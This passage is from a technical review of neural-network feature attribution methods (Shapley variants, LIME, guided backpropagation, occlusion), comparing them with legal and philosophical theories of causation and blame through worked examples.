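The conditional and interventional versions differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not. Every record with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$, so the conditional average is 1. Adding $x_2$ first therefore raises the conditional value by 1/2, and adding it second leaves the value unchanged, for an average increase of 1/4. The interventional version fills in $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, so adding $x_2$ never changes the value.

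Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the dummy axiom, which the Shapley value satisfies only with respect to $v$. The axiom guarantees a score of zero for a feature that never changes $v$, but in the conditional version $x_2$ changes $v$ even though it never changes $F$.

More generally, conditional scores cannot prove functional dependence because they use the network's outputs only on inputs that occur in the data. In this example, $F = x_1$ and $F = x_2$ give the same output for every record, so they get the same conditional scores, although each ignores the feature that the other uses. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that any two models that agree on the data get the same conditional scores, which they regard as an advantage.

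The error also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An ignored feature can get a non-zero score even if it has no real correlation with the features the model uses. If a patient's age, blood pressure and other values are all unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient's record. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature the same score, whether the model uses it or not. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on what counts as similar.

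In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, based on survey data from 25,535 people. Body mass index received non-zero conditional Shapley scores even though the model did not use it, because it correlates with the model's inputs.

Shapley methods that score a feature's importance for predictive accuracy across a whole dataset can have a similar problem. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that, under one common definition, a feature gets zero only if it is independent of both the target and all the other features. Few features in real data meet that condition.

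### Which version of the Shapley value is right?

Janzing and colleagues favour setting features independently, as do Sundararajan and Najmi. Their causal argument is that the interventional average is the expected output after an intervention on the network's inputs. The original SHAP paper proposed the conditional average and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the right quantity, and that estimating the conditional average more accurately makes SHAP worse.

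Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a concern about fairness. If a model obeys a rule against using a certain feature, conditional scores could still make it look as if the model broke the rule. Interventional scores give credit only to features the model uses. In that sense they are "true to the model", a phrase that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also uses.

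Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a model that predicted whether borrowers on a lending website would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is hardly surprising, since the interventional score in a linear model is

$$a_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

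where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the model's output changes when the feature moves to its average. The experiment confirms the formula more than it settles the dispute, but it does show that the interventional score measures something a rejected applicant would want to know.

The best case for conditional scores comes from an experiment by Frye and colleagues on hidden discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but its conditional score was similar to the original's. If other features reveal a person's sex, a network can use them instead of sex itself, and an auditor who looked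 only at interventional scores would miss the substitution.

The zero is still correct as a measure of functional dependence, because changing the entry for sex would not change the output. The conditional score instead measures whether a person's sex carries information about the output. An auditor should care about both. Chen and colleagues also see detecting such substitutes as a use for conditional scores, though they note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can find them too.

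Another objection to interventional scores is that mixing values from different records can produce off-distribution inputs, on which a network may behave erratically. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. The outliers differed from the normal pattern in their first five features. Frye and colleagues then computed both interventional and conditional scores for a detector that found the outliers with 100% accuracy. The interventional scores failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of the outliers when the data contained little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores made far fewer errors. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised a similar objection in risk management, where highly correlated features can get implausibly large interventional scores.

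These are good reasons to distrust the size and ranking of interventional scores. But a non-zero score still shows that the model's output depends on the feature, even when the inputs used to compute it are absurd. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) argues that a developer can manipulate both interventional and conditional scores by changing how the model behaves away from real data.

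People who read the scores may not share researchers' worries about impossible inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of the Shapley value. Analysts rated the explanations from one version the clearest, although it draws each absent feature separately and so produces even more impossible inputs than the usual interventional version.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between conditional and interventional scores depends on the purpose. In their example favouring conditional scores, which comes from cancer biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they were also non-zero for genes that the model had dropped. However, changing the model can have a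 similar effect. An elastic net, which is more common in this field, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so the interventional scores are spread over those genes too.

The interventional version is clearly the right one for finding out whether a network depends on a feature. Even Chen and colleagues, who defend both versions, recommend it for most work on explaining models. The conditional version is useful for learning about the data, but a non-zero conditional score may not be evidence that the network uses the feature.

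### LIME

When LIME fits its simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input, it gives more weight to variations close to the original. The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the attributions. If $\pi(z)$ is the weight of a variation $z$, LIME chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z) \Big( F(z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j \Big)^2$$

often with an added penalty that keeps the explanation simple.

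A linear model cannot fit a curved function exactly, and the regression gives a non-zero coefficient to any feature that correlates with the remaining errors. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, which ignores $x_2$, and suppose LIME draws three equally weighted variations, $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. The outputs are 0, 1 and 4. The linear model $x_1 + 2x_2$ fits all three exactly, so the ignored feature gets a coefficient of 2, twice that of $x_1$. If the sample contained all six combinations of $x_1 = 0, 1, 2$ and $x_2 = 0, 1$, the coefficient of $x_2$ would be zero.

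Drawing more variations makes this kind of coincidence rarer. But if the features are correlated in the sample, the error can remain no matter how many variations LIME draws.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) applies LIME to a function of independent features that equals $2x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $5x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive. LIME wrongly gives non-zero coefficients to $x_1$ and $x_3$, which the function never uses.

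In their main results, across three artificial functions, between 47% and 57% of the features that LIME ranked highest were false positives, as were between 56% and 70% of those that Shapley values ranked highest. But most of these false positives were features that the function uses for some inputs, though not for the input in question. In one of the functions, for example, the sign of $x_6$ determines whether the output is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_3 + x_4$. A non-zero score for $x_3$ when $x_6$ is negative correctly indicates functional dependence, even though $x_3$ had no influence on that output.

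Amoukou and Brunel also prove a theorem about Shapley values for functions made of linear pieces. They take it to show that even "globally irrelevant" features, meaning features that play no part in deciding which linear piece applies, can get credit. Under their formula, a feature that also has a coefficient of zero in every piece gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, so the theorem is consistent with the proof that a non-zero score implies functional dependence.

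LIME's coefficients also depend heavily on the distance within which a variation counts as near the input. Amoukou and Brunel applied LIME to a model trained on 1,000 German credit records with 20 features. When they halved this distance, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign. Because an arbitrary setting can change a coefficient's sign, a non-zero coefficient is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

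*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tries to improve the fit by replacing the linear model with a more flexible one. A closer fit leaves less error that could be attributed to an ignored feature, but it does not guarantee that the feature scores zero. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) provides that guarantee while still using only inputs near the original. It varies the features independently around the input and measures how much the output's variance falls when one of them stays fixed. Fixing an ignored feature does not change the variance, so its exact score is zero.

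*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that LIME can also give non-zero scores to suppressors, which are features that help a model cancel noise in other features. The model does use these features, so it is correct to infer that its output functionally depends on them.

### Guided backpropagation and random weights

Software calculates slopes by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the network layer by layer. Some attribution methods modify this procedure to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, deletes every negative signal that reaches a ReLU. The result is no longer a slope, so the proof for gradient methods does not apply.

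Guided backpropagation can give a non-zero score to a feature that has no effect on the output. For example, the network $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ outputs zero for every $x$. At $x = 1$, ordinary backpropagation sends back $+1$ through the first ReLU and $-1$ through the second, which add up to the correct slope of zero. Guided backpropagation deletes the $-1$ and gives $x$ a score of 1.

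In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking such methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output, and seeing whether the heat maps changed. They also compared heat maps from networks trained on correct labels with those from networks trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but the heat maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers became random, so they could not be showing much of what those layers had learned.

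Taimeskhanov and colleagues later noted that Grad-CAM passes this check, yet in their experiment it highlighted pixels that could not affect the output. The check tests whether a heat map changes when the network changes, whereas the dummy axiom concerns the score of an ignored feature within a single network.

A method can also satisfy the axiom and still produce heat maps that hardly seem to change with the weights. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the outline of a white digit on a black background may appear even if the weights are random. The non-zero scores still correctly show that the output depends on those pixels, since a network with random weights also depends on its inputs, but they don't show that the network has learned anything about digits.

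The table shows when a non-zero score proves that the output depends on the feature. Raskutti and colleagues give a similar overview for a wider range of methods, including ones that measure statistical relevance.

| Method | Does a non-zero score prove functional dependence? | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Yes | The score is exact |
| Gradient times input | Yes | The software computes the slope correctly |
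| Integrated Gradients | Yes | The software computes the slopes along the path correctly |
| Shapley value, baseline or interventional | Yes | The score is exact, or its error is smaller than the score |
| Shapley value, conditional | No | Yes if the features are independent and the averages are exact |
| Grad-CAM | No | It uses one weight for a whole activation map |
| HiResCAM | Only for cells of the activation map | Enlarging the map can spread a cell's score to pixels that don't affect it |
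| LIME | No | Yes if the function is linear, the fit has no penalty and there are enough variations |
| Guided backpropagation | No | It deletes negative signals that might have cancelled positive ones |

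## How do people assign blame by imagining a cause absent, and when does that test fail?

Sundararajan et al. and Ancona et al. rely on the but-for test when they compare attribution with blame. The test checks whether an outcome would have happened without a given cause. It works well when the outcome needed all its causes, but it fails when there were more causes than necessary. Occlusion applies the same test to a network and fails in the same way.

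### The but-for test in law and philosophy

English and American courts usually use this test to decide whether a defendant caused a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes several problems with it, including one that resembles the choice of a baseline. Suppose a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tugboat, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The test requires us to imagine the boat without the defendant's act, but it doesn't specify what happens instead. The crewman may live if the life preserver is still on its hook, but he drowns anyway if heavy seas have destroyed it.

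The test also counts too many things as causes. England could not have defeated the Spanish Armada without oxygen in the air, but hardly anyone would call oxygen a cause of the victory.

The philosopher David Lewis turned the idea into a theory of causation in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out. In this theory, an event $e$ causally depends on an event $c$ if both happened and $e$ would not have happened without $c$. Lewis checks this by considering the possible worlds without $c$ that are most like ours, which normally share our history until just before $c$.

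Lewis holds that dependence is enough for causation but not always necessary. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, who would have fired otherwise, sees this and holds back. The death does not depend on A's taking aim, because B would have killed the dictator instead. Lewis therefore counts $c$ as a cause of $e$ if a chain of dependences leads from $c$ to $e$. A's bullet would not have been in the air if A had not taken aim, and the dictator would have lived without the bullet, because B had already held back by the time it was in the air. This chain makes A's taking aim a cause of the death, and no such chain leads from B to the death.

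### Overdetermination and preemption

An outcome is overdetermined if it has two causes, either of which would have been enough on its own. Suppose two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. The house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the damage. Courts find this result absurd and hold a person who culpably started one of the fires liable.

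In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before another can. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, the but-for test again counts neither as a cause, but courts blame only the first. Philosophers usually discuss a version with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's then flies through the space where the bottle stood. Lewis's chains don't help here, because Billy's rock is already on its way and would shatter the bottle no matter when in its flight Suzy's rock disappeared.

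One repair is to describe the outcome more precisely. Under the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, the test is whether the harm would have happened exactly as it did. Without Suzy's rock, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, so her throw made a difference to the shattering that actually occurred. But *Causation in the Law* points out that with a precise enough description, everything seems to become a cause of everything else. Likewise, a pixel in a network's input may make no difference to the label "fireboat" but change its score from 0.9713 to 0.9712. If the outcome is the exact score, almost every pixel passes the test.

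### Three repairs

**The NESS test**, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that some set of conditions was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that element. The outcome might still have happened without that set. When two fires merge and burn down a house, each is a cause because it forms its own sufficient set with other conditions, such as dry timber. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause, because it belongs to no set that could burn a house that is already gone.

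**The Halpern–Pearl definition** describes a situation by variables and equations, as in a structural causal model. It exists in three versions, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, introduced the latest and simplest. Let $X$ be one variable or several. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. $X = x$ and the outcome both happened.
2. There is an alternative value $x'$ and a set $W$ of other variables such that the outcome would not have happened if $X$ had been $x'$ and the variables in $W$ had kept their actual values.
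3. $X$ contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets conditions 1 and 2.

Condition 3 prevents "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from being the cause of a fire. Condition 2 is the but-for test with the option of freezing other variables, which solves the case of Suzy and Billy. Halpern includes variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's does not hit first. Suzy's did hit first, so Billy's did not hit. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever variables we freeze.

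The two older versions also allow $W$ to take values it did not actually have, with extra restrictions to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. This matters when an outcome is overdetermined, as when lightning and an arsonist's match start a forest fire and either would have been enough. The older versions let us imagine there was no match, in which case the fire depends on the lightning. The same reasoning works for the match, so both are causes. The latest version does not allow this, so only the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is "part of" that cause. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

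The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition are closely related. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a definition based on the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition of that time.

**The degree of responsibility** replaces yes or no with a number. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the original Halpern–Pearl definition and count the smallest number $k$ of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. The degree of responsibility is

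$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

or zero if the event is not a cause. Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. For one voter to become decisive, five of the other ten would have to switch to Mr G, making the result 6–5. So $k = 5$, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5 to begin with, then $k = 0$ and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. After a 1,001–0 vote it is 1/501.

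Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. Those of the eleven voters sum to 11/6, and those of the six winning voters in the close election sum to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that degrees of responsibility lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities.

### What people imagine

None of this shows that people imagine causes absent. They might consider only what happened and trace the mechanism from cause to outcome, as "process theories" of causal judgment hold. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tested the two accounts by recording where people looked. They made 18 videos of two billiard balls colliding, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. In some, the collision knocked ball B through a gate, and in others it kept B out. Some participants rated statements such as that ball A had caused B to go through.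 Others judged only whether B went through the middle of the gate, according to MIT News.

The participants who judged the outcome mostly watched the balls and tried to predict where B would go. Eye movements showed that those who judged the cause tried to work out where B would have gone without A. The more certain people were that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly they judged A to be its cause.

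This is good evidence that people compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause, at least for colliding balls. It is weaker evidence about blame, because people don't blame balls for what they cause. The videos also had only one candidate cause. Gerstenberg and colleagues later used several in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*. Their model combines several comparisons between what happened and simulations of what would have happened otherwise. It matched people's judgments better than a rule based only on what did happen. According to a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, people gave a ball more credit the more certain they were that it affected whether the outcome happened, that it affected how the outcome happened, and that it was sufficient for the outcome.

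People also apply the comparison to complicated events. *Causal Judgment in the Wild* used only election forecasts and the list of states Joe Biden won to predict which states people would say had caused his victory in the 2020 US presidential election.

People can imagine an event not happening in many ways, and they prefer the normal ones. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in 1986 that people find it easier to imagine away an exceptional event than a routine one. Halpern and Hitchcock later built this into a theory of causation. As *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* explains, people thinking about an arson imagine the arsonist not lighting the match, but seldom imagine the air having no oxygen.

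Moral and social rules have a similar effect. If your flowers die while you are on holiday, either the gardener or the Queen could have saved them by watering them, but most people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this kind of judgment in 2008 with a story about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. Participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, although the shortage depended equally on both. To explain such results, Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe proposed in 2009 that a broken rule makes people consider what would have happened if everyone had followed it.

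Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe found in 2017 that when an outcome needs two causes, people give more weight to the one that breaks a norm. But they give it less weight when either cause would have been enough.

### The same cases as attributions

We can see how attribution methods handle these cases using two features that are each 0 or 1, a baseline of zeros and the input $(1, 1)$. Under OR, the output is 1 if at least one feature is 1, as in the example of the house with two fires. Under AND, the output is 1 only if both features are 1.

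A rule from Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, combines the two. The output is 1 if

$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$$

and 0 otherwise. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the sum is 0.6. Removing $x_2$ or $x_3$ leaves 0.5, which is still enough, but removing both leaves 0.4. So $x_2$ and $x_3$ make a difference only together. Removing $x_1$ leaves 0.2, which is too little.

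The table gives each feature's score, treating votes for Mr G as the baseline in the elections.

| Case | Occlusion | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| AND at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Threshold rule at (1, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 11–0 vote, each voter | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 vote, each winning voter | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

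When a model computes the OR of two features and both are present, occlusion gives each a score of zero, although the output would be 0 if both were absent. Courts refuse to conclude in such cases that neither is a cause. Non-zero occlusion scores are more reliable. If the output is either 0 or 1 and the baseline is a value the feature could have had, a non-zero score means that the feature passes the but-for test. Halpern proves that anything that passes this test is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition.

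The Shapley value gives two features the same scores whether the model computes their OR or their AND. It averages the change in output from switching a feature on after the other, which is the but-for test, and the change from switching it on first, which measures what the feature does by itself. Under OR these changes are 0 and 1, and under AND they are 1 and 0, so the average is 1/2 either way. The Shapley values alone don't show whether one feature would have been enough or the output needed both.

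For some functions, however, a feature has a non-zero Shapley value exactly when it passes the NESS test. Suppose the output is 0 or 1, the actual output is 1, and switching a feature on never turns a 1 into a 0. Let $v(S)$ be the output with only the features in $S$ switched on. If feature $i$ has a non-zero Shapley value, there is a set $S$ with $v(S) = 0$ and $v(S \cup \{i\}) = 1$. The features in $S \cup \{i\}$ are sufficient for an output of 1, because switching on the others cannot undo it, and they would not be sufficient without feature $i$. Conversely, any feature that passes the test turns a 0 into a 1 in at least one order of switching, and no negative changes cancel this, so its Shapley value is non-zero. All five cases in the table meet these conditions, so their non-zero Shapley values identify causes, including the ones that occlusion misses.

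The equivalence can fail if switching a feature on can also lower the output. Suppose a man dies if his coffee contains poison ($x_1$) and no antidote ($x_2$). His coffee contains both, so he lives and the output is 0. With plain coffee as the baseline, the Shapley value of the poison is 1/2 and that of the antidote is −1/2. The poison did nothing to bring about his survival, but it gets a non-zero score because it would have killed him without the antidote. Occlusion gives the poison 0 and the antidote −1, which matches how most people would judge the case, since the antidote saved him.

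### Why one number per feature is not enough

Under OR, removing either feature changes nothing and removing both changes the output by 1. No pair of scores can express this, since both would have to be zero and they would also have to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues turned this observation into a property called Sensitivity-$n$. An attribution method has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the effect of removing them together:

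$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = F(x) - F(x_{[S = 0]})$$

Sensitivity-1 describes occlusion. If $n$ is the total number of features, the property is the same as completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

A method that satisfied Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ would predict the effect of every joint removal. With 20 features there are over a million possible removals and only 20 scores, so this can work only for very simple functions. To see which ones, suppose the scores match every removal at every input. Removing all the features gives

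$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(0)$$

and removing all except feature $j$ gives

$$\sum_{i \ne j} a_i = F(x) - F(0, \ldots, x_j, \ldots, 0)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$a_j = F(0, \ldots, x_j, \ldots, 0) - F(0)$$

The right-hand side depends only on $x_j$, so we can call it $g_j(x_j)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$F(x) = F(0) + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

The function must therefore be a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Conversely, occlusion matches every joint removal for any such sum.

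Ancona and colleagues state a stronger result, that their methods satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for all $n$ only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This assumption fails for $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which is nonlinear even though removing both features changes it by the sum of the separate changes. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give the correct scores for this function, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$.

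Gradient times input gives $2x_1^2$ and $2x_2^2$, which are twice the correct values. If this method also has to be correct, each term must satisfy $x_j \, g_j'(x_j) = g_j(x_j)$, so it must be a straight line through zero, possibly with a different slope on each side. The stated result is therefore nearly true for the whole group of methods, but interaction between features prevents single scores from matching joint removals in general, while curvature alone still allows a match.

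Real networks contain many interactions between features. Ancona and colleagues tested networks that classify digits, photographs and film reviews. They removed random sets of features from an input, 100 sets of each size, and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Occlusion did best for small sets, as expected, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients captured the effects of larger sets better. With a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect, because each word contributed almost independently.

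Ancona and colleagues also found what may be a case of overdetermination in a network that recognised handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion did not. When they removed pixels one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, following occlusion's ranking had more effect at first, but following that of Integrated Gradients had more after about 20 pixels. They suggest that removing any one pixel in the middle has little effect because many others provide the same evidence, whereas removing several together lowers the network's score for zero. If so, these pixels can matter as a group even though each has a low occlusion score.

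### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Since a single score hides the difference between OR and AND, some researchers report two. Mothilal and colleagues measure how often a feature's value is necessary for the output and how often it is sufficient. In its simpler form, their measure of necessity is

$$\alpha = P(\text{changing only } x_j \text{ changes the output})$$

over a range of alternative values for the feature. Their measure of sufficiency is

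$$\beta = P(\text{the output stays the same} \mid x_j \text{ is fixed and the others vary})$$

They also define a broader kind of necessity, which counts a feature as an actual cause if it would make a difference under some values of the other features. This definition is much more permissive than Halpern's latest one and comes close to functional dependence.

To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they used programs that search for alternatives, meaning changed inputs that produce a different output. The search could change only the feature being tested when estimating necessity, and all the other features when estimating sufficiency. They tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for 200 people from each of three datasets on income and credit. On the German credit data, changing only one of the top three features produced the requested alternatives less than half the time, and often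 less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three produced them almost every time.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because 17 of the 20 features in this dataset are outside the top three. Higher-ranked features were also generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. The results on sufficiency are clearer. No single top feature was sufficient in the German credit data or the income data, because the search found alternatives nearly every time even when one of those features could not change. The loan grade in a lending company's data came closest to being a dominant feature, but even its sufficiency was below 20%. A high attribution therefore does not guarantee that changing the feature would change the decision, or that keeping it would preserve the decision.

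For the rule $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0. The conference poster by Mothilal and colleagues gives LIME scores of 0.34 and 0.07 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and SHAP scores of 0.69 and 0.28. Two other scores, based on how often the search changed each feature, were between 0.97 and 1 for both features. LIME and SHAP score $x_2$ lower because its coefficient is smaller, although an output of 1 requires both features.

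Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) combine necessity and sufficiency in one score in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*. They give the example of a function that outputs 1 if $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ and 0 otherwise, so $x_3$ has no effect. With an input of $(1, 1, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros, every combination of actual and baseline values gives an output of 0, so the usual methods can give both $x_1$ and $x_3$ a score of zero. Their method instead uses inputs near the original to estimate two probabilities. The first applies when changing the feature changed the output, and is the probability that the output would have stayed the same had other features changed instead. The second applies when changing other features left the output the same, and is the probability that changing this feature would have altered it. The score weights the two probabilities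 by how often each situation arises, and the method chooses the neighbourhood that makes the score as high as possible.

A feature that the model ignores, such as $x_3$, gets a score of zero, and $x_1$ can get a positive score. But a positive score may come entirely from neighbouring inputs, so it does not show that the feature made a difference to this output.

Necessity and sufficiency can also be defined without intervention. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) discusses measuring the sufficiency of $x$ for $y$ by $P(y \mid x)$ and its necessity by $P(x \mid y)$, and notes that such definitions are hard to reconcile with our intuitions about causes. Both probabilities, like conditional Shapley values, can be high for a feature that the network ignores.

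The right measure depends on what the user wants to do. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) places actual causes between necessary and sufficient ones and considers the uses of each. A rejected applicant who learns of a but-for cause knows what to change to get a different decision. One who learns only of an actual cause may know only that some change would remove one guarantee of rejection. Under OR, for example, an applicant with two disqualifying entries has to remove both, which a Shapley value of 1/2 for each doesn't show.

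### How far the analogy with blame goes

Attribution does share the central step of human causal judgment, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened otherwise. People, however, use information that attribution methods leave out. One kind is the mechanism. Consider two small networks:

$$F_1 = x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad F_2 = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both networks compute the larger of their two inputs. If $x_1$ is Suzy's throw and $x_2$ is Billy's, then at $(1, 1)$, where both throw, the first network's output comes from Suzy's throw, and the ReLU that carries Billy's contribution outputs zero. In the second network the roles are reversed. If the ReLU is included as a variable, then under the Halpern–Pearl definition Suzy's throw is the cause in the first network and Billy's is the cause in the second.

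No method that satisfies implementation invariance can do this, because it must give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that assigning blame for an output to the inputs involves no reference to implementation details. The case of Suzy and Billy suggests the opposite, since people blame Suzy because they know how the bottle broke. The axiom is still reasonable for anyone who only wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but blame is the wrong comparison for that purpose.

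Attribution methods also take no account of norms, except those the user supplies through the baseline. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, although an assassin has decided at the last minute not to poison it. Most people would say that the antidote did not save him. If the baseline is plain coffee, the antidote's Shapley value is zero. If the baseline is poisoned coffee, the antidote and the absence of poison would each have prevented the death, so each gets −1/2. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations. People choose plain coffee because they know that coffee is not normally poisoned, but a black image is not really the normal alternative to a photograph of a fireboat.

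Blame also depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent could have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose treatment kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame, if there was no way to know of the danger. The definition leaves out intentions, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral questions. A pixel has neither knowledge nor intentions, so an attribution can correspond at most to a degree of responsibility.

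## Does a feature with a non-zero score matter to this particular prediction?

A feature with a non-zero score may make no difference to the prediction being explained, whatever value the feature takes. If the method satisfies the dummy axiom, the score proves only that the model uses the feature for some inputs. Even when the feature does make a difference to this prediction, its score may not show how the output would respond to a small change in the feature.

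### A score for a feature that changes nothing

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example with three features, each 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 if

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

and 0 otherwise. The output therefore equals $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. A lender might use such a rule to judge employees by their payslips and self-employed people by their tax returns. Let $x_1 = 1$ stand for an employee, $x_2 = 1$ for good payslips and $x_3 = 1$ for a good tax return. An employee with bad payslips and a good tax return has the input $(1, 0, 1)$. The output is 0, so the lender refuses the loan, and it would also have refused if the tax return had been bad.

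Huang and Marques-Silva calculate $v(S)$ by fixing the features in $S$ and averaging the output over every combination of 0 and 1 for the others. The features are independent under this scheme, so the interventional and conditional versions agree, and correlations between features cannot explain the result. The table shows how the average changes when $x_3$ is fixed as well.

| Features already fixed | Average output | Average with $x_3$ fixed too | Change | Weight |
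|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 1/3 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to 1/12 + 1/24, so the tax return gets a score of +1/8. The same eight averages give −1/4 for $x_1$ and −3/8 for $x_2$. The three scores add up to −1/2, which is the actual output of 0 minus the overall average of 1/2.

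The problem remains with a single baseline. If we write the classifier as $x_1 x_2 + (1 - x_1) x_3$ and use a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of −1/2, 0 and +1/2, so the tax return scores even higher. Occlusion and gradient times input give it zero, because both measure the effect of changing $x_3$ while $x_1$ stays at 1.

### Relevance

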